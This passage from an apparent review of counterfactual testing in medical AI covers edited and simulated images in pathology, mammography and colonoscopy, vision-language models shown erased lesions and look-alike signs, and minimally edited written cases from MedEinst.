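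The program under test guided the edits in the melanoma audit by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues and in related work by Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. Singhal and Rai avoided this approach because it may change several correlated features together.

The researchers checked their own edits with three programs that find cells. Across 1,000 images, the correlation between the requested and detected number of cells was between 0.91 and 0.95. For individual cell types, it was 0.61 when measured with the program that had also supplied the training labels and 0.53 with an independent one. Edits to one cell type, such as adding immune cells, are therefore less certain than edits to the total number.

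Singhal and Rai used only tissue from patients with cancer, so they did not test cancer detection. One task was to predict the PAM50 subtype, a class of breast cancer defined by the activity of 50 genes. They measured the response to each edit as half the sum of the absolute changes in the four subtype probabilities. If the probabilities go from 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% to 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the response is (0.20 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20. The percentages in brackets show how often the most likely subtype changed.

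| Image encoder | AUC for subtype | Response to stain brightness | Response to rotation | Average response to four tissue changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.758 | 0.169 (39%) | 0.120 (29%) | 0.155 (34%) |
| CTransPath | 0.832 | 0.218 (37%) | 0.085 (15%) | 0.173 (28%) |
| UNI2-h | 0.869 | 0.246 (35%) | 0.109 (15%) | 0.227 (33%) |

The four tissue changes were larger nuclei, more irregular nuclei, a different number of immune cells, and a different degree of mixing between immune cells and tumour. The most accurate encoder, UNI2-h, also had the largest change in probabilities when the stain changed. Singhal and Rai conclude that accuracy and stability under an edit are distinct properties, so a tester has to measure both. The stability result also depends on the measure used, because the stain changed UNI2-h's most likely subtype slightly less often than the other encoders'.

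The stain and rotation edits are invariance pairs, since neither changes the tumour's genes. Rotation is the cleaner test because it needs no generator, and it still changed the predicted subtype in 15% to 29% of cases. Stain matters more in practice because it is one of the features that let a network recognise the hospital.

Singhal and Rai divide the average response to the four tissue changes by the average response to stain and rotation. This ratio is 1.07 for ResNet-50, 1.14 for CTransPath and 1.28 for UNI2-h, which they take as evidence that the models respond more to biology than to irrelevant variation. But the models respond little to rotation, which lowers the denominator. Dividing by the response to stain alone gives 0.92, 0.79 and 0.92, so a change of stain moved the probabilities more than the average tissue change did.

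The ratio also depends on how large a change the researchers requested in each feature. A larger response to tissue is not always better, and nobody knows how the subtype probabilities should change when a tumour's nuclei grow by a given amount. In a second task, predicting survival, the model with the highest ratio (1.76) ranked patients less accurately than two of the three others.

### A mammogram classifier that followed altered images

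An earlier mammogram study shows how hard it can be to interpret a changed answer. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained a classifier to distinguish mammograms with biopsy-proven cancer from negative ones. They then trained two generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. One generator removed signs of cancer from positive mammograms, and the other added them to negative ones.

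| Original image | Classified correctly | Answer reversed after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 44 of 74 | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| No cancer | 319 of 364 | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| Both | 363 of 438 | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

The researchers were studying attacks in which a hacker alters a patient's images, and they concluded that the altered images had fooled the classifier. That is the right description for a hospital under attack, because a woman whose tumour has been erased from the image still has cancer. But as a test of whether the classifier responds to signs of cancer, the same result might count as a success, since "negative" is the correct answer for an image that shows none.

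Some of the numbers support this second interpretation. By these measures, the classifier responded to generated signs of cancer much as it did to real ones. It detected 59.5% of the real cancers and 65.5% of the cancers added to images it had first called negative. It called 87.6% of the real negative images negative, and did the same for 95.5% of the images from which the generator had removed a cancer it had detected. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the classifier's AUC on the altered images, using the appearance the generator was meant to produce as the label. The AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the real images and their true labels. At a lower resolution, the AUC for the altered images was 0.79.

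The same numbers could arise if the generators had learned to add and remove a pattern that affects the classifier but that no radiologist would call cancer. The discriminator had nearly the same design as the classifier, which makes it more plausible that the two shared a weakness.

Five breast radiologists viewed a mixture of real and altered images and recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered ones as fake. The best also accepted 94% of the real images as real. The least experienced recognised 44% of the fakes and accepted only 61% of the real images, barely better than guessing. After a training session in which they saw 100 originals beside their altered versions, the radiologists recognised between 27% and 70% of the fakes. Many of the alterations were therefore convincing, but the radiologists judged only whether each image was real, so their answers do not show what the classifier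 had relied on.

A better question would have been whether the image showed signs of cancer. If radiologists unaware of the editing saw cancer where the generator had added it and none where it had removed it, the classifier's reversed results would be correct for the new images. If they saw no such change, the edits would have fooled the classifier in the stronger sense. Control edits made with the same generators would also help.

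### Digital breasts with known lesions

In a simulation, the disease comes first and the image follows from it. Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used this approach in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*. Their simulated trial, known as VICTRE, created its images in three steps:

1. The software builds a breast from fat, glandular tissue, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments, and compresses it as a mammography machine would.
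2. In some of the breasts, it inserts lesions at sites where cancer commonly begins.
3. It follows simulated X-rays through the breast to a model of the detector in a particular Siemens machine.

The lesions were either star-shaped masses, 5 mm across and 2% denser than glandular tissue, or clusters of five calcium specks. The trial had 2,986 virtual patients and 30 computational readers, which were statistical formulas rather than diagnostic AI. Their task was easier than a radiologist's because, as *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains, they were given in advance the places where a lesion might be and the shape it would have. The table gives their AUC for the star-shaped masses.

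| Breast density | AUC, ordinary mammogram | AUC, tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fat | 0.972 | 0.996 |
| Scattered glandular tissue | 0.902 | 0.975 |
| Heterogeneously dense | 0.760 | 0.876 |
| Extremely dense | 0.679 | 0.803 |

Every row has the same kind of mass, and only its visibility differs. Unlike in studies of real patients, the researcher knows about every lesion, including those nobody could see. Badano and colleagues made the denser breasts smaller, as they tend to be in real women, so the rows also differ in breast size and thickness. The decline is therefore the combined effect of density and size.

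The AUC of 0.679 also suggests that the image contains little evidence of the mass, because the reader scored this low even though it knew where to look. A more sophisticated reader might score higher, so 0.679 is not a strict upper bound on the achievable AUC.

The FDA researchers compared their simulation results with a trial in which 31 radiologists read images of real women. Tomosynthesis raised the overall AUC by 0.059 in the simulation and by 0.043 in the trial. For masses, the gains were 0.090 and 0.065. For calcium specks, the AUC rose by 0.027 in the simulation but fell by 0.047 in the trial. The fall has a standard error of 0.032, so it might be due to chance, but the two results are more than two standard errors apart.

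The match in the gains is stronger evidence than the match in the AUCs, because Badano and colleagues had adjusted the lesions until the results for ordinary mammograms resembled published ones. They did not look at the tomosynthesis results at that stage, so they could not have adjusted the lesions to produce the gain.

### Testing networks on simulated mammograms

*Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) used the same software to test neural networks. Its dataset, M-SYNTH, has 1,200 digital breasts, half with a star-shaped mass. The researchers varied the radius of the mass (5, 7 or 9 mm), its density (1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 times that of glandular tissue) and the radiation dose (from 20% to 100% of the recommended level). The largest masses did not fit in the two denser types of breast. The combinations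 give about 45,000 images. These comparisons could not be made in patients, because it would be unethical to X-ray the same woman repeatedly to compare doses and impossible to vary the size of her tumour.

Networks trained and tested on M-SYNTH detected larger and denser masses more easily. In most comparisons they did best in fatty breasts and worst in dense ones, while radiation dose made little difference. Each test set had only 50 images. If half of them show a mass, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92, so small differences between conditions could be due to chance.

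These trends could be artifacts of the simulation, so Sizikova and colleagues also trained a network on 410 real mammograms from INbreast, a public collection, and tested it on the simulated ones. It did worse overall but showed similar trends. What it learned from real masses therefore carried over to simulated ones well enough to show which were harder to find. The lower scores are harder to interpret because they could come from the simulated masses or from the unfamiliar look of the images.

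Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025), in *T-SYNTH*, extended the method to tomosynthesis, with 4,500 images with a lesion and 4,500 without. Networks trained on these images again detected larger and denser lesions more easily, and performed better in less dense breasts. The researchers argue that balanced groups and controlled anatomy let them show that these factors caused the differences.

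Both collections vary the lesion in a controlled way, but neither is designed around pairs that show the same breast with and without a lesion. In M-SYNTH, the images without a mass come from different breasts than the images with one. The software could easily supply such pairs by simulating the X-ray of each breast before and after inserting the mass. If both images had the same simulated noise, they would differ only in the lesion and its effects on the X-rays.

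### Lesions drawn into real mammograms

Researchers can add a lesion to a real mammogram instead of simulating the whole breast. Wiedeman and colleagues tried this with a general-purpose diffusion model, giving it a lesion-free mammogram, a circular mask and the prompt "draw a lesion". They also trained a version of the model on 16 real lesions.

They used the results to train detectors rather than to test them. Each training set had 400 lesion-free images and 400 images with a lesion, of which 100 were real and 300 artificial. On real mammograms, detectors trained with lesions from the adapted model did best, followed by those trained with fully simulated images and then those trained with lesions from the unadapted model. All three did better than detectors trained with only the 100 real lesions.

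A drawn lesion can therefore share useful features with real ones, but this does not make every drawn lesion a valid test case. A detector can learn something from a set of images even if many are poor, but a single poor image in a test can count as an error that the detector did not make. The method also reverses the usual problem with erased tumours, because the image shows a lesion in a known place but the woman has none.

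HIPPO avoids part of this difficulty by adding to a normal slide a real tumour that an expert has outlined. Mammograms have no equivalent method, because a patch cut from one woman's X-ray also contains her overlying tissue.

### Physical phantoms

A phantom is a physical model of a body part that a real machine can scan. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* describes a four-slab breast phantom that imitates a compressed breast 36 mm thick. Two of the slabs contained a star-shaped mass about 16 mm across. Breast radiologists considered the mass highly suspicious and said it would have led to a recall.

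At normal clinical settings, an AI program gave the phantom an average risk score of 42, with a standard deviation of 9. The mass was the same throughout, so the variation came from the imaging and the program's response to it. A test on one image per patient cannot reveal this variation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 33 would flag this mass about 84% of the time, and a cut-off of 42 would flag it only half the time.

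Images of phantoms also go through the manufacturer's own software, which reconstructs and sharpens them after the X-ray. Manufacturers keep this software secret, and simulations have trouble reproducing its effects. Wiedeman and colleagues attribute much of the difference between their simulated images and real ones to it. But each phantom shows only one breast, and building another phantom takes much more work than generating a breast on a computer.

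### Known truth and realism

Researchers know what the tissue contains in a simulated image, which they may not in an edited one, but the simulated cancer is only a model. In VICTRE and M-SYNTH, a mass is a star-shaped object of a chosen size and density. T-SYNTH comes closer to a disease process. Its masses grow according to equations for oxygen supply, pressure inside the tumour and the stiffness of the surrounding tissue, and they expand more easily where the tissue is soft. A researcher could change the growth itself and let the signs follow from it. Still, Wiedeman and colleagues acknowledge that their lesions do not capture the variety and severity of real cancers.

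Edited images start from a real patient's image, so most of the anatomy is right and doesn't have to be modeled. The generated part may still contain errors that the usual checks miss. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) examines mammograms from generators trained on real images. Some of the generated breasts were larger than any in the real data. A standard measure of realism, which compares whole collections of images, did not reliably detect misshapen breasts in individual images.

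A simulation is more reliable for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a program will be right in a clinic. If a program finds a 9 mm mass but misses a 5 mm one in the same simulated breast, the images' artificial look is unlikely to explain the difference, because both images share it. If the program misses both, the simulation may be the cause, so a tester should first check that the program can find the most obvious simulated masses. The overall look is less of a concern with edited images, but an expert has to confirm that the sign of cancer has actually appeared or disappeared before anyone can interpret a change in the program's answer.

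Neither approach has yet dealt with benign look-alikes. The lesion-free breasts in these simulations contain ordinary tissue rather than radial scars, so a program that called every star-shaped pattern cancer could score perfectly. To add simulated scars, the programmer would have to specify how a scar differs from a cancer on an X-ray. The test could then show whether a program uses the differences people already know about. Any other differences would still have to come from real, biopsied lesions.

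## Vision-language models shown erased lesions and look-alike signs

A vision-language model receives a question with each image, and the question often names the disease. "Is there a polyp in this image?" reveals what someone suspects, so a correct "yes" may come from the polyp, the question or the general look of a colonoscopy image. Swapping the whole image, as Lotfinia and colleagues and Zafar and colleagues did, cannot isolate the lesion's effect on the answer. To test whether the answer depends on the lesion, Gurram and colleagues erased it and kept the question and the rest of the image the same.

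### The erased-lesion test

The researchers took 507 cases from public collections of colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. In 219 of them, an expert had outlined a lesion. The other 288 were unedited images without a lesion. Diffuse chest findings were left out because no outline can enclose them. For each of the 219 lesions, the models received three images with the same yes/no question:

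1. the original image
2. an erased image, in which the inpainting program LaMa had filled the outline and a margin of five pixels around it
3. a matched control edit, made with LaMa elsewhere in the image

The test covered nine commercial models. Each could enlarge part of the image or adjust its contrast, up to three times in all, before answering, referring the case or asking for a better image. The instructions were to report only findings the model could see. The last column of the table gives the paired discrimination score.

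| Model | Correct on lesion images | Reported the finding on erased images | Reported a finding on lesion-free images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
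| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

The models scored within 6 percentage points of one another on images with a lesion, but differed by about 20 points on images with the lesion erased. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this larger difference.

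The question alone did not produce these reports. For 183 of the lesion cases, the researchers also sent a plain grey image with the same question, and all nine models asked for a better image every time instead of reporting the finding. On the erased versions of the same cases, they reported it 42% to 57% of the time. When given a lesion-free image of another type, such as a brain scan with a question about a polyp, they reported the finding at most 2% of the time. The models Asadi and colleagues tested often described images they had never received, but those models had no explicit option to ask for a better image.

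The wording of the questions explains some of the reports on erased images. Of the 219 questions, 105 asked only whether there was an abnormality or whether the image looked normal, and "abnormal" is the right answer if the image shows some other problem. But on the 114 questions that named a finding, the models reported it on 38% to 54% of the erased images. Warning the models made little difference. On 150 of the cases, the researchers told three models that the question might name a finding that was not there and that reporting an absent finding would be a serious error. The rate of reports on erased images fell from 54% to 44% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 53% to 47% for GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 41% to 43% for Gemini 4 Argon.

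The models reported a finding much more often on erased images than on lesion-free ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups do not always show the same part of the body. For example, the lesion-free colonoscopy images show normal landmarks such as the start of the large bowel, where the surroundings may suggest a polyp less strongly.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also pairs original brain scans with edited versions that swap the tumour's brightness between types of MRI. According to Gurram and colleagues, it has no matched control edit.

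### Whether the lesions had really gone

A model that reports a lesion on an image from which it was erased may be right, because the erasure may have left part of the lesion or a secondary sign, such as the shadow a breast mass can cast on ultrasound. To check for this, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist, both board-certified, read a sample of the images without knowing which were edited. The radiologist's answers counted for the scans and X-rays, and the gastroenterologist's for the colonoscopy images.

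The specialists still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images (44%), and they reported one in 5 of 36 unedited lesion-free images. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the erasures only if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate on erased images was at most 10%. With 36 images, that required the specialists to see no findings, so the erasures clearly failed. The range of 41% to 62% in the main test is therefore not an error rate.

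The specialists did not report the finding on 20 of 36 erased images and 3 of 36 control edits, so their own paired discrimination score is 20/36 − 3/36 = 0.47, the same as Gemini 4 Argon's. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.29 to 0.66, and includes the scores of all but one of the nine models. A score well below 1 is therefore not evidence that a model reads these images worse than a specialist.

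The reply to this objection rests on the 20 erasures in which the specialist did not see the finding.

| Images | Number | Average share on which the nine models reported a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Erased, specialist still saw the finding | 16 | 64.6% |
| Erased, specialist did not see it | 20 | 43.3% |
| Unedited and lesion-free, specialist agreed | 31 | 15.8% |

The models reported the finding on 43.3% of the accepted erasures (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%), nearly three times their rate on lesion-free images that the specialists had also called clear. On the 15 erasures where the specialist had answered "no" rather than "cannot tell", their rate was 37.8%. Residual lesions that a specialist can see therefore explain some of the reports, but not all. Gemini 4 Argon and the specialists each reported the finding on 16 of the 36 erasures, but the specialists had accepted five of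 the model's 16. The model did not report the finding on any of the 31 clear images.

This evidence is still thin. The reading is interim, with one specialist for each type of image so far and more radiologists to come. Another reader might see traces of a lesion in some of the 20. The researchers wrote the rule for this analysis after the radiologist had finished but before they scored the models. In an earlier round with two trainee physicians, only ten erasures looked clear to both. The models reported the finding on 26% of those (interval 10% to 42%), which missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Two of the four readers so far are co-authors of the paper, although all four read without labels.

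The control edit can reveal a model that answers "absent" because of an editing trace, but not one that mistakes the filled patch for an abnormality. The lesion is still in the control-edited image, so "present" is correct whether the model is responding to the lesion or to the patch. Filling the same shape in a lesion-free image would show how often the patch alone leads the model to report an abnormality.

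### A model trained on erased lesions

Gurram and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by training a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on edited images to produce MedScope-4B. They first trained it on 16,000 original, erased, control-edited, lesion-free and deliberately degraded images, each with the expected answer. They then trained it on the best of its own answers, as ranked by a reward that penalised wrong ones. In the last stage, they mixed these images with ordinary medical questions.

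On the main test, MedScope-4B reported the finding on 9.6% of the erased images and was right on 84.9% of the lesion images. It scored 0.758, up from 0.338 for the model it started from. Most of this gain came from the edited images. After only the first training stage, models averaged 0.741 over three runs with edited images and 0.279 without them. When the researchers replaced the edited images with enough lesion-free ones to keep the share of "absent" answers the same, the score was 0.215, so the gain did not come only from saying "absent" more often.

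MedScope-4B's score of 0.758 is well above the specialists' 0.47, which is a reason for caution. On the 16 erasures where a specialist still saw the finding, the model reported it only three times. It may have learned to ignore the traces of a lesion left after an erasure, and similar traces could be real evidence in an unedited image.

The model did less well on new data. On 316 cases from four collections not used during development, it still reported 8.3% of the lesions after they had been erased, but it was right on only 47.6% of the images with lesions, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its score was 0.393, and Gemini's was 0.435. It answered "absent" for all 48 collapsed lungs in this set and for all 100 in a later one. A model that never reports a collapsed lung will not report an erased one either, so the 8.3% is low partly because the model fails to detect the disease.

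The training data help explain this failure. The first stage of training included only four images of a collapsed lung, and the correct answer to 80% of the questions that named the condition was "absent". The model could have learned to answer from the condition's name alone, which is the type of shortcut the training was meant to discourage. The researchers then repeated the training with X-rays of 150 patients with a collapsed lung and 150 without. The new version found 53 of the 100 collapsed lungs and raised 5 false alarms in 100 patients without one.

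### Whether the trained model detects the edits

MedScope-4B might also have learned to recognise LaMa's edits, which do leave traces. A network trained to find them could distinguish control-edited images from unedited ones with an AUC of 0.826. The simplest evidence against this explanation is that MedScope-4B denied the lesion (by answering "absent" or referring the case) on 90.4% of the erased images but on only 14.6% of the control-edited ones.

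Control edits are usually some distance from the lesion, though, so a model might respond to editing traces only where it expects a lesion. To test this, the researchers edited the area around the lesion in several ways. They tested a version of the model that had completed only the first training stage, using 143 lesions it had found on the original images. They repeated most of the edits with TELEA, an older inpainting tool that they had not used in training.

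| Edit | Lesion denied, LaMa | Lesion denied, TELEA |
|---|---|---|
| Region filled elsewhere, lesion intact | 4.2% | 12.6% |
| Ring filled around the intact lesion | 7.7% | 20.3% |
| Lesion erased, then its original pixels pasted back | 7.0% | 14.0% |
| Half of the lesion erased | 19.6% | Not tested |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7% | 92.3% |

Pasting the lesion back into the erased image restored the answer in nearly every case, even though the filled margin remained, so the model's answers depended mainly on how much of the lesion was left. The TELEA ring still had some effect. Its result differed by 7.7 points from that of an edit elsewhere, enough to meet the researchers' own warning threshold. The effect occurred mostly in chest X-rays, where the model missed 12 of 17 intact lesions after the ring edit, compared with 2 of 91 in colonoscopy, breast ultrasound and brain MRI combined. A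 crude ring beside a small spot on the lung may make the spot harder to see, but no reader has checked whether it does.

The full model also did worse with unfamiliar editing tools. On 125 re-edited cases, it scored 0.752 with LaMa, 0.664 with TELEA and 0.640 with Stable Diffusion. On the 111 erasures that the trace-finding network rated least visible, the model scored 0.640, well above the three commercial models in the comparison. It reported the finding on 16.2% of these erasures but on only 2.8% of the more visible ones. Either the traces helped it to answer "absent", or the less visible erasures had left more of the lesion behind.

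Control edits were important in training as well as in testing. A first-stage model trained on erasures without control edits denied 43.2% of intact lesions when TELEA, a tool not used in training, had filled a region elsewhere. A model trained with control edits denied 16.0%. The two models scored similarly on the main test (0.708 and 0.744), which used the same editing tool as training and so mostly hid this weakness.

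The results for Gemini 4 Argon, which had no such training, also show why the control matters. On the 125 re-edited cases, it reported the finding on 32.8% of LaMa's erasures but only 8.8% of TELEA's, which would look like a large improvement without a control. Its score barely changed, however, from 0.536 with LaMa to 0.560 with TELEA, because it also denied more of the intact lesions after a TELEA control edit. Assuming it seldom asked for a better image, the share of intact lesions it denied rose from about 14% to 35%.

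### Unedited frames from the same colonoscopy

Gurram and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of unedited frames from the same patient's colonoscopy video, one showing a polyp and one not. They took 103 pairs from REAL-Colon, a collection of videos from four centres. In most pairs, the frames were 10 to 30 seconds apart or slightly more. The score is the share of polyp-free frames on which the model answered "absent" or referred the case, minus the same share for frames with a polyp.

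MedScope-4B scored 0.243 on these pairs, the same as the model it started from. The researchers then trained another version, MedScope-4B-N, which also learned from about 3,600 unedited colonoscopy frames and 3,000 unedited chest X-rays. They tested it on REAL-Colon, testing each video with a copy that had not trained on it, and on 116 pairs from LDPolypVideo, a collection from a hospital that supplied no training images.

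| Model | Score, edited images | Score, REAL-Colon pairs | Score, LDPolypVideo pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.362 |
| MedScope-4B | 0.758 | 0.243 | 0.422 |
| MedScope-4B-N | 0.744 | 0.534 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.470 | 0.466 | 0.526 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.329 | 0.447 | 0.466 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.306 | 0.320 | 0.302 |

MedScope-4B did much worse on real images than its score on edited ones suggested. It scored far higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on edited images but much lower on REAL-Colon. A smaller experiment with first-stage models separated the effects of the two types of training image and found that each improved performance mostly on its own type of test. On REAL-Colon, models trained with neither edited images nor unedited pairs scored 0.214, and those trained with edited images alone scored 0.223. Unedited pairs alone gave 0.563 and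 both together gave 0.505, though the difference between these two scores could be due to chance. On the main test of edited images, the model trained with unedited pairs alone scored only 0.260, while the one trained with both scored 0.744.

Whether MedScope-4B made progress on real pairs depends partly on the scoring. It reported a polyp on 2 of the 103 polyp-free frames, compared with 15 for the original model. But it asked for a better image on another 12, nearly all from one centre, and the score counts each request as a failure to clear the frame. If only reports of a polyp counted as failures, MedScope-4B would score (36 − 2)/103 = 0.33 and the original model (40 − 15)/103 = 0.24. MedScope-4B would still be far behind Claude Opus 5.5, which would score (73 − 20)/103 = 0.51.

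It was weakest at finding polyps, especially small ones. In the third of frames with the smallest polyps, it reported 5 of 34, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported 19. Gurram and colleagues suggest that training on an erased image teaches a model not to answer from the surroundings but gives it no new example of a lesion. They have not tested this explanation.

The researchers designed MedScope-4B-N after they knew how MedScope-4B had failed, although they finalized its tests before training it. At the new hospital, it did better than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but its lead over Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance. It also lost some of the earlier gain. On the four new collections, it reported 22.0% of the erased lesions, compared with 8.3% for MedScope-4B, although accuracy on lesion images rose from 47.6% to 60.7%.

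The colonoscopy pairs avoid editing traces, but they do not isolate the polyp as closely as a good erasure would. Two frames of a moving video also differ in angle, lighting and how clean the bowel is. REAL-Colon marks only polyps that doctors removed, so a frame labelled polyp-free may contain one that they left.

### Harmless look-alikes beside a suggestive X-ray

Removing a sign doesn't show whether a model can distinguish it from a harmless feature that looks similar. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, tested this by placing a photograph of a patient's body beside a chest X-ray. They chose 40 conditions that can affect both the chest and the outside of the body. Chickenpox, for instance, can cause pneumonia as well as crusted blisters. For each condition, they selected a real X-ray with compatible findings and had an image generator make two photographs of the same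 invented person. One showed a sign of the disease and the other a harmless or unrelated feature that resembled it:

- ordinary acne in place of chickenpox blisters
- purple nail polish in place of nails turned blue by lack of oxygen
- dry skin in place of the cracked "mechanic's hands" of an autoimmune disease

The person, the pose and the background stayed the same. Between one and three board-certified physicians approved the final version of each case.

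Three models described each photograph, once on its own and once with the X-ray, and said what the findings might suggest. When shown both images, they had to describe each one separately. Banerjee and colleagues scored only the description of the photograph. A false positive is a description of a clinically significant abnormality that the photograph did not contain. The first two columns of figures below cover the 40 photographs with a disease sign, and the last two cover the 40 look-alikes.

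| Model | Missed a disease sign, photograph alone | Missed a disease sign, with X-ray | False positives on look-alikes, photograph alone | False positives on look-alikes, with X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.0% | 2.5% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.5% | 2.5% | 35.0% | 45.0% |

The models made many errors on the look-alikes alone, and more when the X-ray was added. Claude Fable 5.1 described no blisters in the photograph of acne until it also received an X-ray that suggested chickenpox pneumonia, when it described a central blister on many of the spots. GPT-6 Astra identified pale-yellow nail polish from the photograph alone. After it also received an X-ray that showed fluid around both lungs, it instead described thickened, discoloured nails, which would fit a rare disease, yellow nail syndrome.

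The X-ray also helped the models find real signs, so its main effect may have been to make them more likely to report signs of disease. Subtracting the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate from one gives a measure of how well a model separated disease signs from look-alikes. Adding the X-ray lowered this measure from 0.53 to 0.40 for GPT-6 Astra, from 0.48 to 0.43 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.58 to 0.53 for Gemini 4 Argon. These drops are smaller than the increases in false positives because the models also missed fewer real signs. The measure is approximate because a report of any significant abnormality could count as a false positive, not just a report of the sign that the look-alike resembles.

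A doctor would also use the X-ray to interpret an unclear rash, but when a model does so, its description of the rash looks like independent support for the diagnosis. Suppose chickenpox and acne are equally likely at first, the X-ray favours chickenpox by 4 to 1, and the photograph favours acne by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 3 for chickenpox, a probability of 57%. If the X-ray leads the model to describe blisters, a doctor might take the description as evidence of 3 to 1 for chickenpox and combine it with the X-ray. This counts the X-ray twice and treats the photograph as favouring chickenpox, which raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%.

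The study has only 40 look-alikes, so a false-positive rate of 45% has a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 62%. The increase is clear when the three models are combined, and for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 separately. Gemini 4 Argon's increase is four photographs and could be due to chance. The study also did not test the models with a normal X-ray or one that suggested an unrelated disease. The published examples, which Banerjee and colleagues selected, suggest the models invented signs to match the particular X-ray, but an X-ray of any disease might have made them expect something abnormal in the photograph.

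Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, decided which descriptions were wrong by comparing them with a caption of what the photograph was meant to show, without seeing the photograph itself. If the generator had added a suspicious spot that the caption omitted, a correct description of the spot would have been counted as a false positive. Such mistakes could inflate the rates, but they are less likely to explain the increase, because both settings used the same photographs and captions. Doctors could check this by reviewing the photographs and the models' descriptions without knowing which descriptions came from a test with an X-ray.

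## Written cases in which one decisive fact is changed

A written case is easier to edit than an image. Replacing a sentence doesn't leave a smooth patch, as editing an image can, and text can include facts that no image shows, such as an illness several years ago. To make a label-changing pair, a writer usually keeps everything that makes the story typical of one disease and replaces the fact that separates it from a competing diagnosis. A model that relies on the general story will give both versions the same diagnosis. The difficulty is that no real patient has the edited history, so the diagnosis counted as correct is the one the writer intended.

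### One pair from MedEinst

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 such pairs covering 49 diseases. Its name refers to the Einstellung effect, people's tendency to repeat a familiar solution after the problem has changed.

One pair describes a young man with chest pain. The correct diagnosis is a collapsed lung in the original version and a pulmonary embolism in the changed one. A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lung, and it often breaks off from a deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a leg vein. The right-hand column of the table reflects general medical knowledge.

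| Line of the case | Diagnosis it favours |
|---|---|
| Man aged 22 | Collapsed lung, slightly |
| Sudden stabbing pain, mainly on the right side of the chest, 6 out of 10, that does not spread | Either |
| Pain gets worse with a deep breath | Either |
| Breathlessness, fast heartbeat, low oxygen | Either |
| Original: he has had a collapsed lung before | Collapsed lung, strongly |
| Changed: he has had a deep vein thrombosis | Embolism, strongly |
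| He smokes | Collapsed lung, slightly |
| A relative has had a collapsed lung | Collapsed lung |
| No foreign travel in the past four weeks | Slightly against an embolism |

The ordinary model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times. Chen and colleagues built a system to check evidence more carefully, and it switched to embolism, but some of its reasons were poor. It counted the lack of a scan against a collapsed lung, although the story mentions no scan for an embolism either. It also wrongly treated the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung.

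### How the pairs were built and checked

The cases come from DDXPlus, a public collection of simulated patients. Language models did most of the editing, in four stages:

1. The researchers kept only patients for whom DDXPlus gave the recorded disease and its closest rival almost the same probability, within 0.5%.
2. A model turned each patient's list of findings into a first-person story.
3. A model picked the phrase that best separated the recorded disease from the rival. It then chose a finding of similar weight from DDXPlus's description of the rival and rewrote only the sentence with the original phrase.
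4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each changed story. A pair stayed in the collection if at least two of them agreed that the story made the new diagnosis plausible and likely.

Four board-certified physicians then reviewed 1,500 of the pairs. They answered seven yes/no questions about each, including whether the diagnoses were appropriate and whether the edit was minimal. Chen and colleagues report that 96.1% of the pairs were valid, which they define as passing all seven questions. But the approval rate on one question was 94.3%, so the share that passed all seven must be slightly lower than they report.

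The approval rate is high either way, but agreeing that a named diagnosis fits a story is easier than arriving at it unaided. The model judges did not have to decide whether the new diagnosis was more likely than the old one, so GPT-5 could approve a pair as a judge and still prefer the old diagnosis when it took the test. Chen and colleagues give no scores for physicians diagnosing the same stories.

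### The bias trap rate

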